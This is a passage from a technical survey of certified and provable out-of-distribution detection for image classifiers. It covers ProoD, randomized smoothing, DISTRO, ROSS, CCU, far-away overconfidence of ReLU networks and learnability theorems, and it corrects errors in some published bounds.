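They first train the discriminator, which has only five layers, using its ordinary output for known images and the upper bound for outliers. They then freeze it and train the classifier on the combined probabilities with the Outlier Exposure loss. The discriminator can also be combined with an already trained Outlier Exposure network without retraining that network, but the guarantees are somewhat weaker.

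The table gives results for a radius of 0.01. The animal photographs are a subset of ImageNet in nine groups.

| Known images | Accuracy | Unknown images | Unaltered AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC of the discriminator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.99% | House numbers | 98.3% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.99% | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.1% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.16% | House numbers | 91.5% | 19.7% | 58.2% |
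| Animals | 97.25% | Cars | 99.9% | 65.7% | 86.9% |

Accuracy and ordinary detection are close to those of Outlier Exposure, which reached 94.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an AUROC of 97.3% against house numbers. The guarantee therefore causes little loss in either, but the guaranteed detection performance is much lower than the ordinary performance.

A better classifier cannot raise the guarantee above that of the discriminator alone. Let q(z) be the upper bound for an unknown image z, so that the ceiling on its confidence is 1/C + ((C − 1)/C) · q(z). The combined model guarantees that a known image x ranks above z only if the confidence of x exceeds this ceiling. That confidence is at most 1/C + ((C − 1)/C) · q(x), so q(x) must exceed q(z). The discriminator alone therefore guarantees every pair that the combined model guarantees.

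The combined model loses some of these pairs because of an adjustment to the discriminator. Training gives known images and outliers equal weight, which makes q rather low even on known images and can harm ordinary detection. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant (3 for CIFAR-10) to the log-odds of q. This raises an upper bound of 0.2 on q to 0.83, and the ceiling on confidence from 0.28 to 0.85.

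Suppose a known image has q = 0.5 and the classifier gives its class a probability of 0.85. Before the adjustment, its confidence is 0.475, which is above the unknown image's ceiling of 0.28, so the known image is guaranteed to have the higher confidence. After the adjustment, its confidence is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.85, so this is no longer guaranteed.

In the main experiments, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was never more than 1.4 points below the AUROC the search reached, so the worst case is already known almost exactly and tighter bounds would hardly help. Larger discriminators did not help either in a comparison of ten designs. Progress would require a discriminator that separates the groups better and still has narrow intervals.

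At a radius of 8/255, about three times the radius used in training, the guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell only from 46.1% to 39.2%.

A detector in use needs a threshold, however, and ProoD's guarantees are poor once one is set. Its guaranteed FPR95 is an upper bound on the share of altered outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, this bound was 100% for house numbers and 99.9% for CIFAR-100, so there is no proof that the detector would flag any altered house number. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method, including theirs, can give useful bounds on this rate.

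A detector can have a guaranteed AUROC above 50% even when its guaranteed FPR95 is 100%. Suppose every unknown image has a confidence ceiling of 0.85, while 55% of known images have confidence 0.9 and the other 45% have confidence 0.8. The guaranteed AUROC is 55%. But a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images can't be above 0.8. Since this is below the 0.85 ceiling, the guaranteed FPR95 is 100%.

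The discriminator alone did somewhat better, with a guaranteed FPR95 of 84.9% for house numbers and 63.7% for cars. In most settings this improvement would not justify using it as the detector, because its FPR95 on unaltered house numbers was 76.9%, compared with 9.1% for ProoD.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a ceiling for any network, including very deep ones. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and averages the confidence. Let p be this average at x. At every input within Euclidean distance r of x, the average is at most

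Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. For p = 0.2 and r = 0.5σ, Φ⁻¹(p) is −0.84, and the ceiling is Φ(−0.34), or about 0.37.

The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and moving x by r moves the whole cloud by r. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, among networks with the same average at x, the average rises most for one that has confidence 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, with the boundary at right angles to the movement. For 20% of the cloud to lie beyond the boundary, the boundary must be 0.84σ from x. Moving x 0.5σ towards the boundary reduces the distance to 0.34σ, so about 37% of the cloud then lies beyond it.

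As Zargarbashi and colleagues point out, the formula depends on the network only through p. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) contrasts smoothing, which needs only the network's outputs, with interval methods, which need access to its structure and weights.

In practice p is an estimate. Cullen and colleagues describe the usual remedy of replacing the sample average with a statistical confidence bound. With 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error allowed, an observed average of 0.20 could come from a true average of up to about 0.22, which raises the ceiling from 0.37 to 0.39. The certificate also applies only to the averaged detector, so the deployed system has to run the network many times on each image.

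The change from the maximum norm to the Euclidean norm is a more serious limit. On a small colour image, a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.01 extends to a Euclidean distance of 0.55. With σ = 0.12, that is 4.6 standard deviations, and the ceiling on confidence is above 0.999 even if the average confidence is at its minimum of 0.10. Reducing r/σ to 0.5 would require σ = 1.1, a standard deviation larger than the whole range from black to white. Smoothing therefore cannot replace GOOD or ProoD at the radii in their experiments, but it can certify low confidence under much smaller changes.

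### Smoothing with a denoiser

Most classifiers make poor predictions on noisy images. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) therefore remove the noise before classification. Their system, DISTRO, cleans the image in a single step with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. A classifier trained with outliers then labels the cleaned image, and ProoD's discriminator limits the confidence as before.

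With CIFAR-10 as the known data, DISTRO had 95.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 98.7% on unaltered images, about the same as ProoD. With its denoiser, it certified the correct label on 82.8% of test images for small Euclidean changes and σ = 0.12, compared with 33.9% for ProoD.

The evidence for OOD detection is harder to read. Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% for Euclidean changes, against 52.4% for ProoD. Their theorem says that if p is above 1/2, the average stays below

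p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

within distance σΦ⁻¹(p). This is valid, but it leaves out the outliers that a good detector handles best, those with low confidence. It also exceeds 1, and so proves nothing, once p is above about 0.66. The standard formula has neither problem.

Franco and colleagues give an image a score of 0 when p is 1/2 or less, whether the image is known or unknown. A score of 0 is not a valid upper bound, since the true one is 0.60 when p = 0.4 and r = 0.5σ. They also apply the bound to both kinds of image, and because it rises with p, it doesn't change the images' ranking. The 89.0% is therefore the ordinary AUROC of the averaged confidence, with all values up to 1/2 tied, and doesn't account for alterations.

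ATOM, a detector trained on altered outliers, scored 97.2% on this measure, but its certified accuracy at the same noise level was zero.

A proper guaranteed AUROC would be easy to compute from the same averages. For a fixed r, one would replace each unknown image's average with its upper bound and leave the known images' averages unchanged. A pair of one known and one unknown image then counts as correctly ranked if Φ⁻¹ of the known image's average exceeds Φ⁻¹ of the unknown image's original average by more than r/σ. For averages of 0.9 and 0.2, the difference is 2.12, so with σ = 0.12 the ranking is guaranteed for changes to the unknown image of up to 0.25.

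In the maximum norm, Franco and colleagues do compute ceilings for the unknown images only. DISTRO and ProoD had nearly the same guaranteed AUROC there, averaging 59.5% and 59.6% over several collections, as expected, because the guarantee comes from the discriminator that both systems share.

### Newer certificates

Recent work on certification mostly concerns predicted labels. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses Lipschitz continuity to derive a new certified radius for smoothed classifiers, with the aim of narrowing the gap between proved and measured robustness. The less computationally demanding certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues, described in the first section, and the Lipschitz detector of Zhang and colleagues also concern labels. None of this work gives a guaranteed AUROC around outliers to compare with those of GOOD and ProoD.

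Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, certify labels against six mild changes, such as a small rotation, blur or added noise. For each image in a calibration set, which needs no labels, they measure the furthest that any of these changes moves the class scores and multiply it by √2. With 999 calibration images and a permitted error of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these numbers. A new image gets a certificate if its highest class score exceeds the second highest by more than the threshold. The probability that an image gets a certificate and still changes its label is then at most 5%, and this limit held in all 84 runs.

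This certificate requires only one run of the network per new image and no Lipschitz constant. But it covers only the six changes, not every image in a ball, and it assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. It also doesn't show whether an image is unknown, since a chimpanzee that the network consistently classifies as a dog would pass.

One could adapt the idea by measuring how much the changes raise confidence on a sample of unknown images. This would give an upper bound on the share of future unknown images on which confidence rises by more than the threshold, but only if those images resembled the sample.

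### Detectors that rest on tests alone

Most detectors designed to withstand alterations come without any proof, as the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) observes. A recent example is ROSS, which Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, apply to networks that are already trained. It makes 25 noisy copies of an image and computes an existing detection score for each. Let m be the median of these scores and v their typical distance from it. The idea is that scores should vary less around known images than around unknown ones. The final score is

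min(m, s₀) + max(0, m − s₀) × (1 + λ/v)

where s₀ is a value that 95% of known validation images exceed, and λ is 0.05. If s₀ = 0.6 and m = 0.9, an image with v = 0.02 scores 1.65 and one with v = 0.1 scores only 1.05. Images with a median below s₀ get no bonus, because some unknown images have scores that are steady but low.

Stoica and colleagues compare ROSS with PRO, a method from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025). PRO searches near each image for the lowest score, on the premise that confidence falls more easily for unknown images than for known ones. On CIFAR-10, when unknown images were altered by up to 8/255 to raise their scores, AUROC was 3.5% for an ordinary score called GEN, 10.5% with PRO and 54.3% with ROSS.

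The noise level sets the balance between altered and unaltered images.

| Noise level in ROSS | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered by up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

These figures are upper limits on the worst-case results, since a better search could only lower them. Stoica and colleagues mostly aimed their alterations at the underlying score, not at ROSS itself. A smaller test with alterations aimed at ROSS gave results that were no worse. That is reassuring, but other detectors have passed such tests and later failed. Earlier work reported almost perfect AUROC for ATOM under alteration, but Meinke and colleagues searched more thoroughly, within a smaller radius, and reduced ATOM's AUROC to 14.4% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

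Kalita and Singh found a similar weakness in a score based on how steady a prediction is. The score separated altered from unaltered images with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for confidence. Someone could evade it by also choosing alterations that kept the prediction steady, although far fewer alterations then succeeded.

The median in ROSS could be certified, but the bonus for steadiness would need a separate bound. By the same argument as for averages, moving the image by a distance r cannot raise the median above the Φ(r/σ) quantile of the original scores, which is the 69th percentile for r = 0.5σ. But a change of 8/255 in every pixel value is a Euclidean distance of 1.74. If the noise level of 0.1 uses the same pixel scale, this distance is 17 times the noise level, and the bound is useless.

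Comparing a certified detector with a tested one sets a proved minimum for worst-case performance against a tested maximum, so a higher tested score does not show that a detector is more robust. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) made this kind of comparison when it judged that certified methods could not yet compete with networks trained on altered images at a radius of 8/255. ProoD's guaranteed 39.2% and the 54.3% for ROSS also come from different networks and test images, but even on the same ones they would not establish which detector has the better worst case.

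### From a labelled outlier to a new input

Every guaranteed AUROC above is computed on images that someone has already labelled as unknown. The guarantee covers all small alterations of those images, but not other unknown images. The same GOOD network, at the same radius, had a guaranteed AUROC of 78.0% on clothing and 3.3% on letters, and nobody could have proved either figure before having the images. Each figure is a good statistical estimate for other unknown images from the same source, but only weak evidence about images from a new source.

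A confidence ceiling around an unlabelled image does not help decide what the image shows (see the first section). If the image is an unusual dog to which the classifier assigns low confidence, a low ceiling only proves that the detector will also wrongly flag slightly altered copies.

Like the covered radii of the third section, ceilings around training outliers apply to new images without labels. One can find such a radius without K by enlarging the ball around an outlier until the ceiling reaches the threshold. But the balls are likely to be small compared with the distances between images. GOOD and ProoD train for a radius of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, while for at least 82% of CIFAR-10 test images the nearest training image is 0.22 or more away in the same norm. If outliers are spaced at all similarly, even balls around 50 million of them would contain hardly any new photographs.

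A deployed detector can still use a local bound on images it accepts, provided it is a lower bound. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an image has an averaged confidence of 0.9. The smoothing formula, applied in reverse, guarantees that the average stays above 0.5 within a distance of 1.28σ, which is 0.15 for σ = 0.12. If the image is an altered copy of some original within that distance, the detector would have accepted the original as well, so the alteration did not cause the acceptance. But an unaltered photograph of an animal outside the classes would also pass this check if its averaged confidence were 0.9.

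## What can be guaranteed when test inputs are not close

The core inequality limits confidence near a training outlier, but the limit rises with distance and eventually passes 1. Beyond that distance, a smooth network may have any confidence. A guarantee for such inputs requires a change to the network or an assumption about the data.

### Why smoothness does not help far away

Suppose a two-class network takes a single number x. Known inputs lie at 1 (first class) and −1 (second class), and the training outliers lie at 3 and −3. For positive x, the first class score minus the second is

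s(x) = 3 · ReLU(x) − 4.5 · ReLU(x − 1)

and for negative x the two classes swap roles.

| x | s(x) | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (known input) | 3 | First | 0.95 |
| 3 (training outlier) | 0 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 5 | −3 | Second | 0.95 |
| 10 | −10.5 | Second | 0.99997 |

Training has worked perfectly here, since the network is confident on the known inputs and completely unsure at the outliers. The network is also smooth, with K = 0.75, so the gap of 0.45 gives a covered radius of 0.30. The detector is therefore guaranteed to flag every input between 2.7 and 3.3, but it accepts every input from about 3.65 onwards.

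Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that nearly all ReLU networks behave like this in almost every direction. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, a straight line going outwards from the origin must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

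In that last region, the score of class k at the point αx is α · (vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. As α grows, the gap between the score of the class with the largest vₖ · x and the other scores grows linearly, so that class's probability tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same vₖ in any region, so ties for the largest vₖ · x occur only in a negligible set of directions.

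Adding 1.5 · ReLU(x − 3) to the example would make s exactly zero for all x above 3, but nothing in ordinary training favors that exact value. If a slope of 0.01 remained, confidence would reach 0.95 about 294 units beyond the outlier. A smaller Lipschitz constant therefore only moves the problem farther away. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, has the same effect.

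Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To measure how much scaling is needed in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and confidence was still above 95% on over 98% of them.

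Training can reduce this effect. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be unsure at the most confident point they could find near each noise image. For CIFAR-10, this raised the median factor to 45.3 and lowered the share of overconfident images within the valid range to 3.4%. For house numbers, the share was still 50.2%.

### Networks that become uncertain far away

Some classifiers don't have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), one for each training input xᵢ. Far from all the training inputs, every term is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues give an explicit distance beyond which the class probabilities are nearly equal too. For example, with ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, every probability is within 0.01 of 0.10 once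 the nearest training input is more than 2.64 away. They left a similar result for neural networks as an open problem.

*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* does so with a method called Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), which adds two density models to an ordinary classifier. One, p_in, estimates how common an input is among known data, and the other, p_out, how common it is among outliers. If p̃ₖ is the classifier's own probability for class k, the combined probability is

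pₖ(x) = [p̃ₖ(x) · p_in(x) + (λ/C) · p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)]

where λ is the assumed ratio of unknown to known inputs. Let ρ = p_in(x)/(λ · p_out(x)). Since p̃ₖ is at most 1,

confidence ≤ (1/C + ρ) / (1 + ρ)

This tends to 1/C as ρ tends to zero, for any classifier. ρ tends to zero far from the known data because both density models are mixtures of Gaussians, and every Gaussian for outliers is wider than every Gaussian for known data.

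In a one-dimensional example with ten classes and λ = 1, suppose known data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Then ρ = 2 · exp(−0.375x²), and the ceiling on confidence falls from 0.70 at x = 0 to 0.16 at x = 3 and 0.1002 at x = 5.

The CCU theorem gives a distance from the training data beyond which confidence is at most (1 + ε)/C, but the last term of the published distance is too small by a factor of √2. In the example with ε = 0.1, the published formula gives a distance of 2.63 for a training input at 0. Confidence at that distance can still be 0.22, twice the bound of 0.11. Restoring the factor gives the correct distance, 3.72. The error does not affect the conclusion that confidence tends to 1/C.

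CCU can also bound ρ over a whole ball. The experiments used balls around 200 images of uniform noise. None of the balls contained a training or test image, and confidence inside them was provably at most 1.1/C. A search for the most confident image in each ball reduced the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure to 0%, while CCU's AUROC stayed at 100%. CCU's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for ordinary training.

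Near the known data, however, CCU's ceiling is practically 1. Suppose each density is a single Gaussian with the same centre, and the outlier Gaussian is twice as wide. In d dimensions, ρ at the centre is 2^d, which for a small colour image is 2^3072. Typical known inputs lie about √d standard deviations from the centre, and ρ falls to 1 only at about 1.36 times that distance, so the ceiling is useless for any unknown image closer to the centre than that. More Gaussians help somewhat, but Meinke and colleagues note that such mixtures are too weak to model complex images.

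ProoD gets its guarantee for far-away inputs from its discriminator, which estimates the probability q that an input is known. The log-odds of q are a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant. Training forces these weights to be negative, and the layer's outputs cannot be negative because it uses ReLU.

Far out along a line, those outputs are β · Ux plus a constant, where β measures the distance travelled and U is a fixed matrix. No component of Ux can be negative, because the corresponding output would eventually fall below zero, which a ReLU doesn't allow. If Ux is not zero, at least one output grows without limit, and its negative weight drives the log-odds to minus infinity. Then q tends to 0 and confidence to 1/C. The argument fails for a leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down instead of setting them to zero, because a large negative output times a negative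 weight raises the log-odds.

Meinke and colleagues found that Ux was non-zero in every case they checked, but the theorem gives no distance at which the log-odds become low. If the log-odds start at 5 and fall by 0.02 per unit of distance, they reach −5 after 500 units, whereas no two 32 by 32 colour images are more than 55.4 apart in Euclidean distance.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add a class for unknown inputs and train it on outliers. The ordinary class scores are weighted sums of the network's features, while the added class's score is a weighted sum of the squared features, with only positive weights. As the features grow large, their squares grow faster, so the added class eventually has the highest score.

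For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues prove that this happens along almost every line, under a condition similar to that of Hein and colleagues. For other networks, they prove only that no known class's probability tends to exactly 1, so it could still tend to 0.999. The additional class may also need a very large feature value to get the highest score. For example, with a single feature G, if an ordinary class scores 2G and the additional class scores 0.001G², the additional class has the higher score only when G exceeds 2,000.

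Rashid and colleagues also point out that layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed size for each input, keeps the scores bounded. This prevents confidence from tending to 1, but confidence can still be as high as 0.999.

### The region between

Proofs that cover inputs far from the training data and proofs that cover inputs near training outliers still leave a large region uncovered. For example, if a network's classes include cats but not dogs, a new photograph of a dog is probably outside the covered radius of every training outlier. The photograph also has ordinary colours and edges, so a simple density model places it among the known data. Neither kind of proof limits the network's confidence on it.

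Could a better method close the gap without further assumptions? Learning theory shows that it could not.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study algorithms that learn from known data alone. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error that any detector in a given family can achieve. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of known and unknown distributions considered.

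Overlap between the two distributions is enough to make this impossible. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and unknown ones evenly from 1 to 3. If 10% of test inputs are unknown, the best detector accepts everything between 1 and 2. If 90% are unknown, the best detector flags everything in that range. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot use them to choose between these detectors. Whatever share of the overlap the chosen detector flags, its error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least 20 percentage points in one of the two cases.

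Fang and colleagues turn this into a general test. Detection is learnable only if the lowest total error equals the weighted sum of the lowest errors on known and unknown inputs separately. In the example, that sum is zero, because accepting everything makes no mistakes on known inputs and flagging everything makes none on unknown ones. The lowest total error is 5%, so detection is not learnable. They also prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on the share of unknown inputs.

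Removing the overlap isn't enough. Suppose a million and one different numbers are picked at random between 0 and 1. Known inputs are spread evenly over a million of them, and every unknown input equals the remaining number, x. The rule "accept everything except x" makes no mistakes.

An algorithm that trains on 1,000 known inputs cannot find x. A new known input is almost certainly not in the training sample, and neither is x. Both are random numbers, and the sample contains no information about either, so the detector accepts each with nearly the same probability a. If half of the test inputs are unknown, the expected error is (1 − a)/2 + a/2, or 50%, the same as guessing. A larger training sample does not help in general, because the construction can use a larger set of numbers.

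Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use the same family of rules, each of which excludes a single point. They prove that detection remains impossible even if the algorithm can decide when it has enough data and can choose any detector. The family's VC dimension, the largest number of points to which its rules can give every combination of labels, is 1, because no rule rejects two points. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. The construction therefore refuted a conjecture from the 2022 conference version of the work by Fang and colleagues, that families learnable in ordinary classification are also learnable in OOD detection when they contain a perfect detector.

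These theorems concern the worst case over all allowed distributions. They imply that any proof of a detector's success must exclude some of these distributions, but not that a detector will fail on real photographs.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap, provided that the number of possible inputs is finite and the family of detectors is rich enough. The algorithm can then accept the training inputs and reject all others. The number of possible digital images is finite, but it is about 10^7398 for 32 by 32 colour images, so the result has no practical use for them.

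Another result covers known data that come from one of finitely many distributions within a bounded input space. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each known distribution, a single detector is nearly the best possible both on that distribution and on every unknown distribution that may occur with it. To use this result, a designer must therefore restrict the unknown distributions in advance.

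The conditions of Garov and Chaudhuri are easier to interpret. The first is that every unknown input is more than τ away from every known input, where the distance τ is given. The detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of a known training input and flags everything else. It needs no outliers, and it never accepts an unknown input, however far that input is from any outlier. As the training set grows, the share of known inputs it wrongly flags tends to zero. If the known inputs also lie in a bounded region, one can calculate in advance how many training inputs are enough.

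This detector can wrongly flag most known test images. Suppose unknown images were just over 0.22 from the CIFAR-10 images in the maximum norm. With τ = 0.22, the detector would flag at least 82% of known test images, because that share has no training image closer than 0.22 (see the fifth section).

Another condition is that the probability density of the known inputs, or alternatively of the unknown ones, changes gradually. Suppose the known and unknown distributions do not overlap, and the density f of the known data has Lipschitz constant L. Then f is zero at every unknown input, so any point x is at least f(x)/L from all unknown inputs. With f(x) = 0.5 and L = 2, that minimum distance is 0.25. The detector estimates f and accepts the regions where it is high enough. Training cannot enforce this condition, because it concerns the smoothness of the data distribution rather than that of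 a classifier.

Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection is learnable if the known data have a density and fill a convex region. The detector then accepts every weighted average of known training inputs. The convexity condition is implausible for photographs, since the average of two pictures of cats is usually not a picture of a cat. Even when the condition holds, no single sample size is enough for every such distribution.

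### A known limit on the share of unknown inputs

Unlabelled data from deployment allow a different kind of guarantee. Let π be the share of unknown inputs in those data. For any score and threshold, the shares of inputs that the detector accepts satisfy

accepted(mixture) = (1 − π) · accepted(known) + π · accepted(unknown)

One can measure the share of inputs that the detector accepts in a clean sample of known inputs and in the unlabelled mixture. Given π, the fraction of unknown inputs in the mixture, one can then solve for the share of unknown inputs that the detector accepts, without identifying any of them. For example, if π = 0.1 and the detector accepts 95% of known inputs and 87% of the mixture, it accepts (0.87 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1, or 15%, of the unknown inputs.

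Si Liu, Risheek Garrepalli and colleagues used this identity to derive a guarantee in their 2018 paper *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*. PAC ("probably approximately correct") means that the guarantee holds up to a small error with high probability. Their procedure chooses a threshold that catches a required share of the unknown inputs.

An upper bound on π is enough. If the true share is 5% but the designer uses 10%, the calculation in the example overestimates the share of unknown inputs accepted, giving 55% instead of 15%. The designer would then choose a stricter threshold than necessary, which is safe but causes more false alarms. This holds as long as the detector accepts known inputs at least as often as unknown ones.

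The main drawback is the amount of data needed, because dividing by π magnifies sampling errors. With π = 0.1, a standard bound requires about 316,000 inputs in each sample to estimate the accepted share of unknown inputs within 5 percentage points at every threshold, with 95% probability. Halving π roughly quadruples that number.

The guarantee limits how many unknown inputs are missed, but it doesn't limit false alarms. If the score separates known and unknown inputs poorly, catching 95% of the unknown ones may mean flagging most of the known ones. The guarantee assumes that the known inputs in the mixture follow the same distribution as the clean sample, and that future unknown inputs follow the same distribution as those in the mixture. If a hospital changes its scanner, the first assumption fails, and the calculation may attribute the change to unknown inputs.

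### Gaussian classes in feature space

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that the features of each known class follow a Gaussian distribution, with a different mean for each class but the same covariance. Let dₖ(x) be the Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean of class k. Their score is

GEM(x) = log Σₖ exp(−dₖ(x)²/2)

If the classes are equally common, this score equals the log density of the known data plus a constant. Flagging low scores then means flagging inputs from regions where known data are rare.

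A classifier's confidence can stay high far from the known inputs. Suppose two classes have means 2 and −2 and standard deviation 1. The ideal classifier's confidence at x = 10 is almost exactly 1, although known inputs very rarely occur there. The GEM score at x = 10 is about −32, compared with about 0 at a class mean.

For their main theorem, Morteza and Li also assume that the unknown inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. They bound the difference between the averages of exp(GEM) on known and unknown inputs, but this does not bound either error rate. exp(GEM) is a sum of exponentials, and in 512 dimensions the average of each one is at most 2^(−256), or about 10^(−77), so the difference is tiny even when known and unknown inputs are easy to separate.

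Under the same assumptions, one can calculate error rates directly. If there is one known class and the mean of the unknown inputs is 10 standard deviations away, a detector that accepts 95% of known inputs will accept practically no unknown ones when there are two features. It will accept about 11% of them when there are 512 features, because random variation in so many directions makes the shift harder to detect. In Morteza and Li's simulations, errors also increase with the number of features or classes.

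On real data, the score did not always outperform the alternatives. With known inputs as the positive group, its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 57.0%, the same as for the distance to the nearest class mean and better than the energy score's 73.6%. On CIFAR-10 it was 37.2%, worse than the energy score's 33.0%. Real features may not be Gaussian, and even a perfect estimate of the known density gives the best detector only if unknown inputs do not concentrate where known inputs are common. Feature collapse makes them concentrate there.

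A designer can test the Gaussian assumption on held-out known inputs. If it holds and there are 512 features, the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to its class mean should average about 512, and about 5% of the distances should exceed 566. Large deviations from these values show that the assumption is wrong, but passing the test does not prove the assumption, and the test gives no information about unknown inputs.

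### Abstaining after receiving the test inputs

In their 2020 paper *Beyond Perturbations*, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues let the algorithm examine the unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to reject. The test inputs may come from any distribution, but the algorithm needs a family of classifiers that contains a perfectly correct one.

1. Find a classifier h in the family that labels every training input correctly.
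2. Look for another classifier in the family that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The correct classifier agrees with h on every training input. When the search stops, the accepted inputs on which the two disagree, and which h therefore misclassifies, make up at most a share ε of all test inputs. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The rejected region contains no training inputs and has a fairly simple shape, so few future known inputs can fall into it. With n training inputs, n test inputs and a family of VC dimension d, both error rates can be about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

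If classifiers in the family can assign the label "unknown", the same argument covers unknown inputs. It even applies to the construction with a million and one numbers, at least when unknown inputs are common, because the number x then appears repeatedly among the test inputs but never in training. The rule that excludes x agrees with "accept everything" on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs, so the algorithm rejects x. The impossibility theorems do not apply because they allow the algorithm only known data.

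This guarantee is not achievable for deep networks. Step 2 requires searching over all networks of a given design, and nobody can do this exactly. The VC dimension d of a ReLU network is also usually at least comparable to its number of parameters. For WRN-40-2 and 50,000 images, √(d/n) is about 6.6, so the bound is useless, like the one for the gradient filter in the fourth section. The approach is more realistic for a simple classifier on top of a frozen encoder. For example, a linear classifier with 500 features and two labels has d = 501, so √(d/n) is about 0.10, though the omitted factors would raise this.

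### Assumptions, guarantees and checks

| Assumption | Guarantee | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The input is far from the known data, and the classifier uses CCU | Confidence is close to 1/C | Compute ρ at the input |
| The input moves outwards without limit, and the classifier uses ProoD | Confidence tends to 1/C, at no stated distance | Confirm that Ux is non-zero, then enlarge test inputs and watch q |
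| The input moves outwards without limit, and a ReLU network has an additional class with squared features | The additional class eventually wins | Enlarge test inputs and record when it wins |
| Unknown inputs are more than τ from known ones | A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of known training inputs never accepts an unknown one | Search held-out unknown inputs for a counterexample, and count the known inputs flagged |
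| The known density changes gradually and does not overlap with unknown inputs | Detection is learnable | No reliable check exists for images |
| The share of unknown inputs is below a known limit | The detector catches a chosen share of unknown inputs from the same source | Label a random sample of the mixture |
| Feature classes are Gaussian with equal covariance | The GEM score ranks inputs by the density of known data | Compare held-out Mahalanobis distances with their predicted distribution |
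| The test inputs are available, and a simple family contains a correct classifier | The detector accepts few mistakes and rejects few known inputs | Compare d with n, and label a sample of accepted inputs |
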